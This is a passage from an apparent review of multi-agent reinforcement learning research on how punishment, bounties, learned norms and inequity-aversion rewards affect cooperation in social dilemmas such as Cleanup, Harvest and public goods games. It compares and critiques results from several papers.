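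Zhao and colleagues did find such a dependence. With a penalty of 1 and a cost of 0.525, runs with identical settings ended in either widespread cooperation or almost universal defection. In the successful runs, a few cooperators formed small clusters, which grew and merged. Players in these runs had learned to cooperate if they saw at least two cooperators, counting themselves, and to defect otherwise. The outcome also depended on the population's history. When the researchers raised the cost until cooperation collapsed and then lowered it again, cooperation did not return at the cost where it had collapsed.

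Learners can thus respond well to punishment that someone else guarantees. But a penalty that was slightly too small left them worse off than no penalty at all, even when it always targeted the right agents.

### When agents earn a bounty for punishing

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, a 2023 preprint that became a journal article in 2025, Dasgupta and Musolesi let the agents decide whether to punish and allowed them to punish cooperators as well as defectors. They had five agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma over 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each, and repeated each experiment twenty times. Each agent had separate deep Q-networks for playing the game, for punishing and, in some versions, for choosing a partner.

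They compared two kinds of punishment. In direct punishment, each player decides after a round whether to punish its partner. In third-party punishment, two agents drawn at random from outside the pair decide instead, one for each player. Some populations could use both.

In some versions, agents also chose their partner for the episode by looking at everyone's public reputation, and the chosen agent could not refuse. Cooperating raised an agent's reputation by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1. Punishing a defector raised it by 2, while punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. A popular agent played more games, so a reputation for punishing defectors might have made up for some of the reward it lost by punishing.

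Punishing cost the punisher 10 points and the target only 3, a far worse ratio than in the human experiments. If the target had defected, however, the punisher received a bounty. Dasgupta and Musolesi tried two sizes:

| Bounty for punishing a defector | Net result for the punisher | What the populations learned |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | −3 | neither to punish nor to cooperate |
| 12 points | +2 | both to punish and to cooperate |

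Punishing a cooperator earned no bounty, so it always cost the full 10 points.

The failure with the smaller bounty strongly supports the claim that plain learners do not find useful punishment, because it occurred in every population, including those whose agents could choose their partners by reputation. Agents that knew one another's reputations and remembered past interactions, but could not punish, also failed to reach cooperation.

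With the larger bounty, punishing a defector brings an immediate net gain, and the punisher receives the whole bounty. The bounty also depends on what the target did, so agents can learn from their own rewards whom to punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare this to a legal system in which a central authority defines the offence and private enforcers may take the offender's property. They add that the bounty could also represent an intrinsic reward. Either way, the designer has decided in advance that defection deserves punishment, so the success of these populations does not count against the claim, but it does show that agents can learn to enforce a rule if enforcing it increases their own reward.

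The agents still had to learn to tell defectors from cooperators. Punishing a defector gains an agent 2 points and punishing a cooperator loses it 10, so an agent that punishes indiscriminately comes out ahead only if more than five in six of its targets are defectors. In the populations with direct punishment, agents punished many cooperators early on, which discouraged cooperation and kept defection high. But widespread defection also gave them many chances to earn the bounty. After about 140 episodes, they began to target defectors more accurately, and they soon stopped punishing cooperators. Cooperation rose sharply around episode 350. Once defectors became rare, agents had little to gain from punishing, so they punished less and some defection survived.

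Under third-party punishment, agents targeted defectors more accurately at the start, and cooperation rose sooner. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that it may have risen too fast for the agents to finish learning whom to punish, because they no longer met enough defectors to practise on. The agents kept punishing some cooperators until the end, and each such mistake lowered the group's total by 13 points.

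The different kinds of punishment therefore ranked differently on cooperation and on collective return, all with the larger bounty:

| Punishment available | Cooperation at the end | Collective return at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | lowest | second highest |
| Direct, with choice of partner | slightly above direct alone | highest |
| Third-party, with or without choice of partner | higher than with direct punishment | lower than with direct punishment |
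| Both kinds | highest | lowest |

The populations with both kinds of punishment also reached cooperation fastest, but they had twice as many opportunities to punish by mistake. Populations with direct punishment alone defected slightly more but wasted much less. The same conflict between cooperation and welfare appeared in the human experiments and in the model of Nguyen and colleagues.

The bounties make these returns look better than they would if the group had to supply the points for enforcement itself. A punished defector loses 3 points while the punisher receives a bounty of 12, so at least 9 of those points must come from outside the group. The group loses only 1 point in total when a defector is punished, but it would lose 13 without the bounty. This matters most early in training, when there are many defectors to punish.

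Partner choice made populations steadier when punishment was direct. Without partner choice, small waves of defection and punishment continued after episode 750. Agents in every population with partner choice learned to select cooperators almost all the time. They did not learn to prefer agents that punished over agents that did not, although under direct punishment they came to favour those that had mostly punished defectors. A good reputation could add to a punisher's reward, but it never replaced the bounty in these experiments.

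## What has to be added to make punishment work?

Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents learned to punish defectors only when a bounty exceeded the cost of punishing. Agents need a reason to punish and a way to tell which behaviour to punish, since fining cooperators makes punishment a weaker deterrent to defection.

### Letting the punisher keep the fine

An agent has a reason to punish if it keeps the fine. Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2021), in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, gave Q-learners this incentive in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each round, an agent cooperates or defects and at the same time names an action to penalise: cooperation, defection or neither. If its partner takes the named action, the fine moves from the partner to the agent. A wrong guess carries no penalty, so punishing never lowers the punisher's own reward and is not costly punishment in the strict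 sense. An agent also has no reason to leave punishment to others, because it would miss out on the fines.

In this game, two cooperators earned 1 each and two defectors earned nothing. A defector facing a cooperator earned 1.5, and the cooperator lost 0.5. A fine of 2 worked best. With that fine, an agent whose partner cooperates and names defection earns 1 by cooperating and 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 by defecting. Agents with fines consistently settled on mutual cooperation after about 500 rounds, whereas some runs without fines ended in mutual defection.

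However, an agent can collect a fine even if the named action does no harm. Suppose everyone cooperates and names defection, so nobody collects anything. An agent that switches to naming cooperation then takes 2 points from every partner, so its partners would do better to defect. Schmid and colleagues analysed the game and found cycles of this kind and no stable equilibrium. They suggest that the agents may have settled on cooperation anyway because they explored less and less as training went on.

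The flaw is easier to see in larger groups, where some agents learned to penalise cooperation. Schmid and colleagues had groups of 32, 64 or 128 agents decide whether to put 1 unit each into a pot, which the game doubled and divided equally. Randomly matched pairs could fine each other. Cooperation rose above 90% at all three group sizes with fines, but stayed low and unstable without them. However, with 64 agents and a fine of 160, only about 50 agents learned to cooperate and penalise defection. The rest penalised cooperation, although about 10 of them cooperated themselves and about 4 defected.

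By these figures, each of the 50 agents has a 14 in 63 chance of meeting an agent that fines it for cooperating, so it loses about 36 points per round on average. Full cooperation earns it only 1 point. Cooperating is still better for it than defecting, which would lose it about 127 points. These losses don't show up in the collective return, because every point one agent loses goes to another.

### Practising on a harmless rule

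A bounty avoids this flaw if the designer gives it only for hitting offenders. The agents still have to learn to recognise an offender, get within range and aim. The experiments on taboo berries show how they can get better at this.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) uses the foraging game from the same team's preprint, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. Eight agents forage together for 1,000 steps, earning 4 points per berry. Eating a taboo berry marks an agent as an offender. One kind of berry is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent starts to earn only 1 point per berry.

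The mark is a change of colour that only the other agents see. Hitting an unmarked agent with the beam costs the punisher 20 points and the target 35. If the target is marked, the punisher receives those 35 points and so gains 15 overall. An agent that fires indiscriminately therefore breaks even only if four in seven of its targets are marked. Köster and colleagues compared three conditions, with 15 populations in each of the two that had a taboo:

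| Condition | Taboo berries | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | none | never learned to avoid the poison |
| Important rule | the poisonous one | learned to avoid it, and earned more than without rules |
| Silly rule | the poisonous one and a harmless one | avoided the poison better, and earned the most midway through training |

The returns in the table include the losses from punishing. The taboo helps with temporal credit assignment. By the time the poison takes effect, an agent has eaten many other berries, but with the taboo it may lose 35 points soon after eating the poisonous one, nearly as much as nine berries are worth.

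The benefit of the harmless taboo is more surprising, because each punishment for breaking it lowers the group's total by 20 points and prevents no harm. Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to practice at punishing. Punishing a marked agent takes the same skills whichever berry it ate, so a second taboo gives agents more offenders to learn on. Agents then enforce both taboos better, which makes it easier to learn which berries to avoid.

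They tested this by taking agents out of training and placing each in an otherwise empty room with a single berry or a marked player. Agents from the silly-rule condition were quicker to punish the marked player and more likely to avoid the poisonous berry. Among populations with only the important rule, those that punished more early in training also had less poisoning later (a correlation of −0.79). Among populations with both taboos, the correlation was only −0.39 and not statistically significant.

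The advantage in collective return was temporary. It was statistically significant in three of ten training periods, and in two after correction for the ten comparisons. The preprint found a more lasting benefit in that populations with two taboos did not relapse into punishing unmarked agents, whereas some with only one did. The harmless taboo also tended to help more when more kinds of berry or a longer delay made the poison harder to identify, though the pattern was uneven.

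### Learning what the group disapproves of

In the berry game, the designer decides what counts as an offence. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the agents decide this in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, a public record stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and not firing as approval.

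Each agent trains a classifier on this record, a neural network that estimates the probability that an agent in a given scene would fire. If the estimate is at least 50%, the agent treats the behaviour in that scene as something the group disapproves of. It receives an intrinsic reward for firing in such a scene and an intrinsic penalty for firing in any other. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice the reward. An agent that doesn't fire gets neither, so it loses no points directly by letting an offender go.

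The classifier's output also goes into the network that chooses the agent's actions. That network learns from both extrinsic and intrinsic reward, so the agent has an incentive to punish in line with the group and to avoid being hit. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts takes 10 points from the target and removes it for another 25 steps.

Vinitsky and colleagues used two games where agents must agree on how to cooperate as well as do their share. In one, agents replant a field with red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green, and none prefer blue. In the other, a version of Cleanup with two kinds of waste, apples grow only if agents clean more of one kind than of the other. In both games, an agent's colour shows what work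 it last did, and eating can turn the agent grey, so free-riders are easy to spot.

Groups with the classifier and its intrinsic reward were more likely to settle on one berry colour or one kind of waste, and they earned more than groups of plain learners. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in Cleanup, so the gain must have come from a change in whom the agents hit, not from fewer hits.

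A useful norm forms when early behaviour happens to favour it. The classifier learns which behaviour agents fire at, but its training includes no information about whether that behaviour is harmful. If many agents happen to plant blue early on and fire at those who don't work, the classifiers learn this pattern, the intrinsic reward strengthens it, and the group can settle on blue berries, even though no agent prefers a blue field to a red or green one. Results varied widely between runs because they depended on this early behaviour.

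Even the blue norm may be better than no norm in this game. If each colour grows in proportion to its share, a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even mix of three colours, and that gain outweighs the loss of the favourite berries. In a game without such a large reward for agreement, an arbitrary norm could do more harm. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that some games might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

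The classifier also has to stop learning at some point, and the researchers froze it after 50 million steps. When it kept learning, collective return rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents stop committing an offence, the record no longer contains examples of it, so the classifier stops predicting the group's disapproval. Another possible reason is that agents still exploring at random hit some cooperators, and the classifier learns to recommend those hits. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than plain learners but worse than agents with the public record.

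### Selecting norms by what they earn the group

*The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) uses norms that do not depend on early chance. The model stores a norm as a table with one entry for every pair of roles, such as "hunters take 2 points from foragers" or "hunters pay cleaners half a point." Every agent has to apply the table to its neighbours, so second-order free-riding is impossible. The sanctions only move points between agents, and no agent can lose more points than it has.

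A search procedure begins with a random table of rules, changes some entries and lets a group of selfish learners choose their roles under the new rules. It keeps the change if the group's average payoff, minus a small deduction for each rule, goes up. Yaman and colleagues interpret this search as cultural evolution, in which groups with better norms replace others, but they simulate only one group at a time.

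The norm search was tried on a game about maintaining a settlement. Foragers and hunters bring in food, and hunting earns more but needs at least five hunters in the same neighbourhood. Cleaners and soldiers earn nothing, but without them waste and attacks ruin everyone else's earnings. Selfish learners without sanctions all became foragers. Under one of the norms that the search found for this game, hunters take 2.28 points from each neighbouring forager, give each cleaner 0.57 and give each soldier 0.42. Two of these three rules are rewards, so much of the division of labour depended on reward rather than punishment.

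Groups with evolved norms earned more than groups whose members valued their neighbours' payoffs, and came closest to the best arrangement found by a direct search over everyone's roles. Good norms were harder to find in a second game, in which agents grazed a common pasture. With the usual deduction for complicated norms, only 4 of 30 searches in one version of this game and 7 of 30 in another produced a norm that sustained the grass.

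Yaman and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory sanctions can make selfish learners adopt almost any behaviour. The good results therefore depend on a search that already measures the group's welfare, which independent learners cannot do for themselves.

### A fixed rule that adapts to the target

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the group norm with each agent's own estimate of harm. Each agent has a network that takes the scene and the other agents' actions as input and assigns a probability to each action that one particular agent, the target, might take. Training pushes these probabilities towards actions that lower the observing agent's reward, while a second term keeps them spread out. The observer counts the target's action as a defection if its probability is higher than an even spread would give, which is 1/8 when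 there are eight possible actions. The network is trained before the agents learn how to act in the game, and then stays fixed.

The agent punishes a defection with a probability of one minus the share of past time windows that count as failures. The probability starts at 1. If three out of four windows failed, the agent punishes a quarter of the defections it sees. A window counts as a failure if the target defected at least as often as in the window before, or about as often as it had on average. Windows with very few defections never count as failures, because punishment may be keeping defections rare.

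When it does punish, the strength of the punishment depends on how harmful the network considers the action, with 1 for the worst action available. In a public goods game with partial contributions, the strength was 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 for contributing 0.1 and 0.70 for contributing 0.2, and full contributors went unpunished. The agent then learns from this total:

total reward = reward from the environment − *c* × (strength of all punishments it imposes) − δ × (strength of all punishments it receives)

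Here *c* is the cost of punishing at full strength and δ is the fine at full strength.

### Does the convergence proof hold?

Tang and colleagues offer a proof that agents with this rule converge to mutual cooperation in the public goods game. Write *n* for the number of players, *e* for each player's endowment and *r* for the factor that multiplies the pot. Contributing is then better than keeping the endowment by

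*er*/*n* − *e* + (*n* − 1)δ.

The last term is the total fines a contributor avoids. With the numbers from the earlier five-player example, contributing is worthwhile if each fine is above 0.1, the same threshold as before.

This calculation assumes that all four others punish every defection at full strength, which the adaptive formula does not guarantee. If each of them punishes with probability *p*, the fine has to exceed 0.1/*p*, and a few early failures could lower *p* so far that a fine of 0.2 no longer deters defection.

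The experiments also differ from the proof. Tang and colleagues tried fines and punishment costs from 0 to 1.4. Fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at any cost, but a fine of 0.2 did so only when punishing cost 0.4 or less. In the proof, the cost makes no difference because an agent pays to punish others whether or not it contributes, so a fine of 0.2 should have been enough at every cost. Tang and colleagues suggest that a high cost makes cooperation harder to learn when the fine is small. That may be right, but the proof does not account for this effect.

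The agents' learned policies choose only the ordinary moves in the game, while the frozen network and the formula determine the punishments. Punishing reduces an agent's reward, but the agent cannot learn to avoid that loss by leaving defectors unpunished, so the design rules out second-order free-riding.

If agents could choose whether to punish, they would be tempted to leave it to others. In the public goods game, Tang and colleagues usually set both the fine and the cost of punishing at 0.7, so one punisher is enough to deter defection and the other three agents could save the cost. The proof shows that agents learn to contribute if punishment is certain and strong enough, but it does not address whether selfish agents would keep punishing.

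### Results in four gridworlds

Tang and colleagues next tested the method in four games, setting the cost of punishing equal to the fine. They chose each fine to outweigh what an agent could gain by defecting. The last three columns give the group's reward from the environment with the full method, with an untrained network in place of the harm predictor, and with the probability of punishing fixed at 1:

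| Game | The dilemma | Fine | Full method | Untrained predictor | Always punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game, 2 agents | Any coin earns 1 point, but taking one of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2 | 1.1 | 24.63 | 0.01 | 24.62 |
| Snowdrift, 4 agents | Clearing snow earns everyone 6 but costs the clearer 4 | 2.1 | 119.62 | 31.80 | 119.46 |
| Stag Hunt, 4 agents | A hare earns 1 alone, while a stag earns 10 to share but takes two hunters | 0.4 | 18.96 | 0.01 | 18.96 |
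| Foraging, 12 agents | Forbidden berries earn some agents 4 but reduce ordinary berries from 3 points to 1 for good | 0.7 | 439.28 | 60.65 | 438.76 |

Agents trained with the method learned fastest in the Coin Game. In Snowdrift, they learned to clear all the snow. In Stag Hunt, they hunted stags together, and in Foraging, the agents that could eat forbidden berries learned not to. In Stag Hunt and Foraging, agents trained with the method also earned more than those trained with any alternative that Tang and colleagues tried.

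The harm predictor accounts for nearly all of this success. Without a trained predictor, agents punish the wrong actions and the group does badly in every game. The adaptive probability raised the group's reward by less than 0.2% in every game. When all agents use the method, they soon stop defecting, so there is hardly any punishment to adjust. The adaptive probability matters more against opponents that always defect, because the agent stops wasting points on punishing them. But an opponent could exploit this by defecting until the punishments fade.

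These scores leave out the points agents lose by punishing and being punished. One punishment at full strength in Snowdrift removes 4.2 points from the group, so the comparison does not show how many points the agents had left. Tang and colleagues also did not test the method in Cleanup or Harvest. Their training formula for the predictor uses the observer's reward at the same step, but taking the last apple in a patch may not affect other agents until hundreds of steps later, so the predictor might not identify overharvesting as harmful.

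One of the alternatives comes closer to testing whether agents can learn when to punish. It gives each agent a second network that learns whom to punish, and trains both networks on the whole group's reward. It solved none of the four games. Selfishness cannot explain the failure, because the agents shared the benefits of punishing. Learning which punishments help seems to be hard even when agents are rewarded for how well the group does.

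Versions of two earlier designs also did badly. Agents that could keep the fines earned lower returns than plain learners in three of the games, because they pursued fines and neglected the game. When agents got an intrinsic reward for following the group's norm, both agents in the Coin Game ended up punishing every action and collected no coins. Tang and colleagues credit this second method to Yaman and colleagues, but its name and intrinsic reward come from Vinitsky and colleagues, so the version tested may differ from the original. With only two agents, each can also easily learn from the other that everything deserves punishment.

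### Punishment and intrinsic reward together

Tang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume, as earlier methods do, that punishing benefits the punisher. Their own method assumes instead that agents keep giving up reward to punish and cannot refuse. Zhao and colleagues make a similar assumption about their cooperators, as do Yaman and colleagues with their compulsory sanctions. In all three cases, a designer has removed the decision about whether to punish, which plain learners get wrong.

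The other designs leave the decision to the agent but change its rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues add an intrinsic reward. The berry game adds a bounty, which Köster and colleagues say could represent either an intrinsic or an extrinsic reward. The two are equivalent for the learner because it learns from their sum. An experiment with a bounty therefore tests an intrinsic motive for punishing as much as punishment itself.

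The time-out beam in Harvest is the main exception, but it worked mostly by removing harvesters. When punishment has to work by deterrence and reduces the punisher's own reward, the successful designs have so far relied on a built-in motive or a fixed rule. People may be similar, since anger seems to have led Fehr and Gächter's subjects to fine free-riders.

An intrinsic reward can lead an agent to punish, so punishment and intrinsic reward are not mutually exclusive. The reward does not have to be defined in terms of punishment. For example, an agent whose intrinsic reward falls when it earns less than others has a reason to fine those who earn more.

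## Can a fairness reward replace fines?

Hughes and colleagues built a fairness reward with two parts. Aversion to being behind lowers an agent's reward when others earn more, which gives it a reason to fine them. Aversion to being ahead lowers an agent's reward when it earns more than others, so it might clean the river or spare an apple even if nobody threatens it with a fine. The claim that fairness can replace fines is mainly about aversion to being ahead, which they found could solve some dilemmas "without resorting to punishment." They first presented this work as *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), then softened "resolves" to "improves cooperation in."

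### A utility that counts other people's payoffs

The idea comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people exploit chances to free-ride but sustain cooperation once they can punish free-riders, even though punishing is costly. They showed that both facts make sense if some people care about equity. In their model, player *i* in a group of *N* values an outcome by its own payoff r*ᵢ* minus two penalties:

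U*ᵢ* = r*ᵢ* − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(r*ⱼ* − r*ᵢ*, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(r*ᵢ* − r*ⱼ*, 0)

Each sum runs over the other players *j*. The first adds up how far player *i* is behind those who earn more, and the second adds up how far it is ahead of those who earn less. The weight α measures aversion to being behind, and β measures aversion to being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt argue that α is larger than β for most people, though Hughes and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.

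The five-player public goods game shows what each weight does. A player who keeps its unit always ends up 1 unit ahead of every contributor. The table gives a player's utility without any aversion, and then with a weight of 0.8 on one aversion at a time:

| Other players who contribute | Contribute | Keep | Keep, if averse to being ahead | Contribute, if averse to being behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
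| 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

A player averse to being ahead does better by contributing if three or four of the others contribute. If two do, it does equally well by contributing or keeping its unit. When all the others contribute, any β above 0.4 makes contributing the better choice, because the player would gain 0.4 by keeping its unit.

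Aversion to being ahead thus turns the dilemma into a Stag Hunt, as punishment did for Zhao and colleagues' learners. In Schelling diagram terms, this aversion can remove greed but not fear. If nobody else contributes, a player who keeps its unit isn't ahead of anyone, so the aversion has no effect.

Aversion to being behind makes contributing less attractive, because a contributor among free-riders suffers from both the comparison and the lower payoff. It can help cooperation only if the player can lower the free-riders' payoffs, for example with a fine. Hughes and colleagues call this the indirect mechanism, and they call the effect of aversion to being ahead the direct mechanism.

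### Comparing rewards over many steps

Fehr and Schmidt's formula needs a single payoff for each player, but agents in a gridworld earn rewards at different steps. If they compared only their rewards for the current step, an agent would be ahead when it ate an apple and level again one step later. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running sums:

new sum = γλ × old sum + reward at this step

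Here γ is the discount factor, and λ is a number the designer chooses to make old rewards fade faster. The sums replace the payoffs in the two penalties, but the first term is still the agent's reward for the current step. An agent therefore incurs a penalty at every step while the sums differ. (The last term of the published formula misprints *i*'s index as *j*'s.) Demir and colleagues use the same running sums to study agents with unequal opportunities, where equal earnings may not be fair.

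Suppose five agents have sums of 10, 2, 2, 2 and 2, ignoring the fading. With a weight of 0.05 on being ahead, the leader loses 0.05/4 × (8 + 8 + 8 + 8) = 0.4 points per step. With a weight of 5 on being behind, each of the others loses 5/4 × 8 = 10 points per step. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results in the games with these two, so the weights are not estimates of how people feel.

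An agent that is behind can avoid much of its loss by firing once. Firing takes 1 point from the agent and 50 from the leader, so the agent's sum falls to 1 and the leader's to −40. The agent is then behind only the three bystanders, by 1 point each, which reduces its reward by 5/4 × 3 = 3.75. With the point it lost by firing, its reward for the step is −4.75 instead of −10. Firing therefore improves its reward immediately, whereas a plain learner would benefit only when the apples grew back, and would share them with everyone else.

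The three bystanders do even better, because they end the step with no loss. A milder form of second-order free-riding remains, since each agent would rather someone else fire but gains by firing if nobody else does.

This incentive depends on how large the fine is relative to the reward the punisher loses by firing the beam. An agent that fires catches up with the leader but falls further behind the bystanders. With these weights and five agents, a lone punisher gains only if the fine is more than 4.8 times its own loss. The beam's ratio of 50 to 1 is far above that, but at 3 to 1, the ratio in the experiments of Herrmann and colleagues, firing would leave this agent worse off.

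Aversion to being behind can also lead to revenge. If the fined leader has it too, its sum of −40 now lowers its reward by about 209 points in that comparison. Firing at any of the three bystanders would reduce this loss to 161, including the point it loses by firing. If everyone in a group is averse to being behind, one fine could therefore set off several more, and some would hit agents that had done nothing wrong.

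### Why a small weight can matter

A weight of 0.05 on being ahead may still change behaviour when an apple is worth a whole point, because the agent incurs the penalty again at every step until the apple has faded from its running sum of rewards. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), which used the same weight in a later experiment, set γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.95. With these values, each sum keeps 94.05% of its value from one step to the next, so about half of an apple has faded after 11 steps.

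With this rate of fading, one extra apple costs an agent that stays ahead of everyone

0.05 × (1 + 0.9405 + 0.9405² + …) ≈ 0.84 points.

The apple is then worth only about 0.16 points to the leader, or 0.27 if later penalties are discounted. The penalty is half as large for an agent ahead of two of the four others, and zero for an agent behind everyone. Although the aversion's weight is small at each step, its total effect is comparable to a weight of 0.84 in the one-shot game, where 0.4 was enough to make full cooperation stable.

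The aversion may not have to cancel the whole gain from defecting. Hughes and colleagues point out that agents must learn to defect by exploring, and that they defect badly at first. If the gain is small, agents that start out cooperating may do worse while they learn to defect, and so never switch.

### Checking the motives with buttons

Hughes and colleagues tested whether the two aversions lead to the behaviour that economists see in people. In the Dictator game, a person decides how much of a sum of money to give to an anonymous stranger. A selfish person would give nothing, but most people give between 10% and 50%. Hughes and colleagues built three gridworld versions with two agents in separate rooms, where one agent could press a button:

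| Game | Apples at the start | What the button does | Agents that pressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | all in the left room | sends the left agent's uneaten apples to the right room | averse to being ahead |
| Give apples | twice as many in the left room | adds apples to the right room, at no loss to the left agent | averse to being ahead |
| Take apples | twice as many in the left room | lets the right agent remove the left agent's uneaten apples | averse to being behind |

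Plain learners behaved selfishly, as expected. Agents averse to being ahead gave apples away even in the first game, where giving could only reduce their extrinsic reward.

The third game is more relevant to punishment. An agent averse to having less than the other destroyed apples that it could never have eaten, although the other agent had done nothing wrong and had only started with more. The aversion depends on who has more, regardless of how they got it. In Harvest, such an agent would have the same reason to fine an agent that happened to find a dense patch as one that stripped a sparse patch.

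### Results in Cleanup and Harvest

In the main experiments, Hughes and colleagues compared groups with one of the two aversions to groups of plain learners. These were the results:

| Fairness reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion to being ahead | large gain in cooperation | small gain in collective return, apples eaten and sustainability, with all five agents averse |
| Aversion to being behind | no gain | much larger gain, even with only one averse agent |

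Plain learners failed to reach good outcomes in either game. In Cleanup, groups of five agents averse to being ahead found solutions in which two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the collective return was high.

The formula allows this division of labour, even though it may look unfair for a group of fair-minded agents. Suppose three agents in the orchard have sums of 10 and two cleaners have sums of 2. Each of the three is ahead of two others, so it loses 0.05/4 × 16 = 0.2 points per step, half of what it would lose if it were ahead of all four others by the same amount. It would have to give up apples to reduce that loss. The cleaners lose nothing, because they are averse only to being ahead.

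In Harvest, a single agent averse to earning less than the others was enough to make the group's harvesting sustainable, because it fined agents that took too much. Hughes and colleagues call the result grossly inefficient because the group lost huge amounts of reward to fines, and they compare this to the waste in human experiments.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists collective returns of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest for the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, compared with 89 and 485 for its own plain learners. Different researchers trained the two sets of agents in separate runs, so part of the difference may come from the training. Fines can be large relative to these scores, since 15 hits at 51 points each remove 765 points, more than the inequity-averse agents' entire collective return in Harvest.

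*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation* also reports that in Harvest, one agent sometimes never learns to collect apples, and the group then scores very well because it has one fewer harvester. Both research teams sensibly left out such runs, since an agent's failure to learn could otherwise have been mistaken for restraint. Time-outs can create the same confusion when they merely remove harvesters.

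### What happens when the fairness reward comes late

These gains may arise because the fairness reward makes selfish behaviour less profitable. Hughes and colleagues tested whether the reward's timing also matters by delaying it. In Cleanup, the delay removed the benefit of aversion to being ahead. In Harvest, aversion to being behind led to effective policing only if the penalty came at the time of the overharvesting.

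The learning method helps explain why. The agents used asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), in which one part of a neural network chooses actions and another part estimates *V*, the discounted reward the agent can expect from its current situation. The network judges an action at step *t* by its advantage:

advantage = *u*ₜ + γ*u*ₜ₊₁ + … + γᵐ⁻¹*u*ₜ₊ₘ₋₁ + γᵐ*V*(situation after *m* steps) − *V*(situation at step *t*)

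Here *u* is the sum of extrinsic and intrinsic reward. If the advantage is positive, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action. Only rewards from the next *m* steps enter the calculation directly. Later rewards count only if *V* already predicts them, and learning to predict them is hard when their cause is an apple eaten long before.

A prompt penalty for being ahead falls within those *m* steps, so the agent can connect it with the apples it has just eaten. If the penalty comes late, the agent may already be at the river and may learn to avoid cleaning instead. Similarly, if an agent averse to being behind is penalized long after a rival stripped a patch, it may fine whoever is nearby, and the rival cannot learn what the fine was for.

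The test therefore supports the idea that inequity aversion works as an early warning. It doesn't show that timing is the whole explanation, because a late penalty can do harm as well as fail to help. A prompt intrinsic reward unrelated to fairness might work just as well if it discouraged the same actions.

### Why the two games need different aversions

Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to what agents must learn in each. In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty fastest by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for others to eat. The intrinsic reward therefore encourages the action the group needs, and agents soon discover this by trial and error.

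Fines are less useful there. A fine makes staying in the orchard less attractive without making cleaning more attractive, and a fined agent could respond in many ways that don't help the river, such as keeping its distance from the agent that fined it. Aversion to being behind gives agents another reason not to clean, because an agent at the river falls behind those who are eating.

In Harvest, fining an agent soon after it strips a patch discourages that action at the right time and place, and the agent doesn't have to find a new behaviour to replace it. Aversion to being ahead gives a poorer signal. Hughes and colleagues say it is noisy because it depends on where the apples are, which changes quickly.

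Aversion to being ahead also has a simpler problem in Harvest. If five agents strip the orchard at the same speed, none of them is ahead, so none is penalised. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of selfish agents in Harvest. The agents used up the apples but still scored 0.99 out of 1 for equality.

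The difference between greed and fear suggests a similar explanation. Guo and colleagues found greed in Cleanup and fear in Harvest, and the public goods example shows that aversion to being ahead can remove greed but not fear. An agent in Harvest that expects others to take the last apple gains nothing by sparing it, and would not be ahead of them if it took its share. Guo and colleagues' estimates came from a different implementation of the games, so they only make the explanation more plausible.

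Hughes and colleagues conclude that aversion to being ahead is particularly effective in public goods dilemmas, and aversion to being behind in commons dilemmas. But they tested only one game of each type, and the two games differ in other ways, such as the distance in Cleanup between where agents work and where they collect the reward. In a commons where some agents could easily take far more than others, aversion to being ahead might work better than it did in Harvest.

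### Did fairness replace the fines?

In Harvest, the fairness reward did not replace fines. The successful agents were averse to being behind, and they restrained the others by fining them. The fairness reward motivated these agents to punish, so it replaced the bounty that other designs give punishers, but it still relied on fines to change the others' behaviour. Without the fining beam, an agent averse to being behind could catch up only by eating faster, which would make overharvesting worse.

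Cleanup provides better evidence for replacement, since agents averse to being ahead cooperated there without heavy losses to fines. But none of the experiments that Hughes and colleagues describe removed the beam, so the agents could still fine each other. The result shows that agents can cooperate without relying on fines when fines are available, but it leaves open whether the possibility of being fined affected what they learned.

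The formula suggests that this possibility mattered little. Suppose all five agents have sums of 2 and one fines another. The punisher loses 1 point for issuing the fine and ends up 49 points ahead of its target. It then loses about 0.6 points more in that step for being ahead, and keeps losing points as the gap fades. An agent averse only to being ahead therefore has less reason to fine others than a plain learner does. Random fines early in training could still have affected what the agents learned, although agents learn very little about cleaning from such fines.

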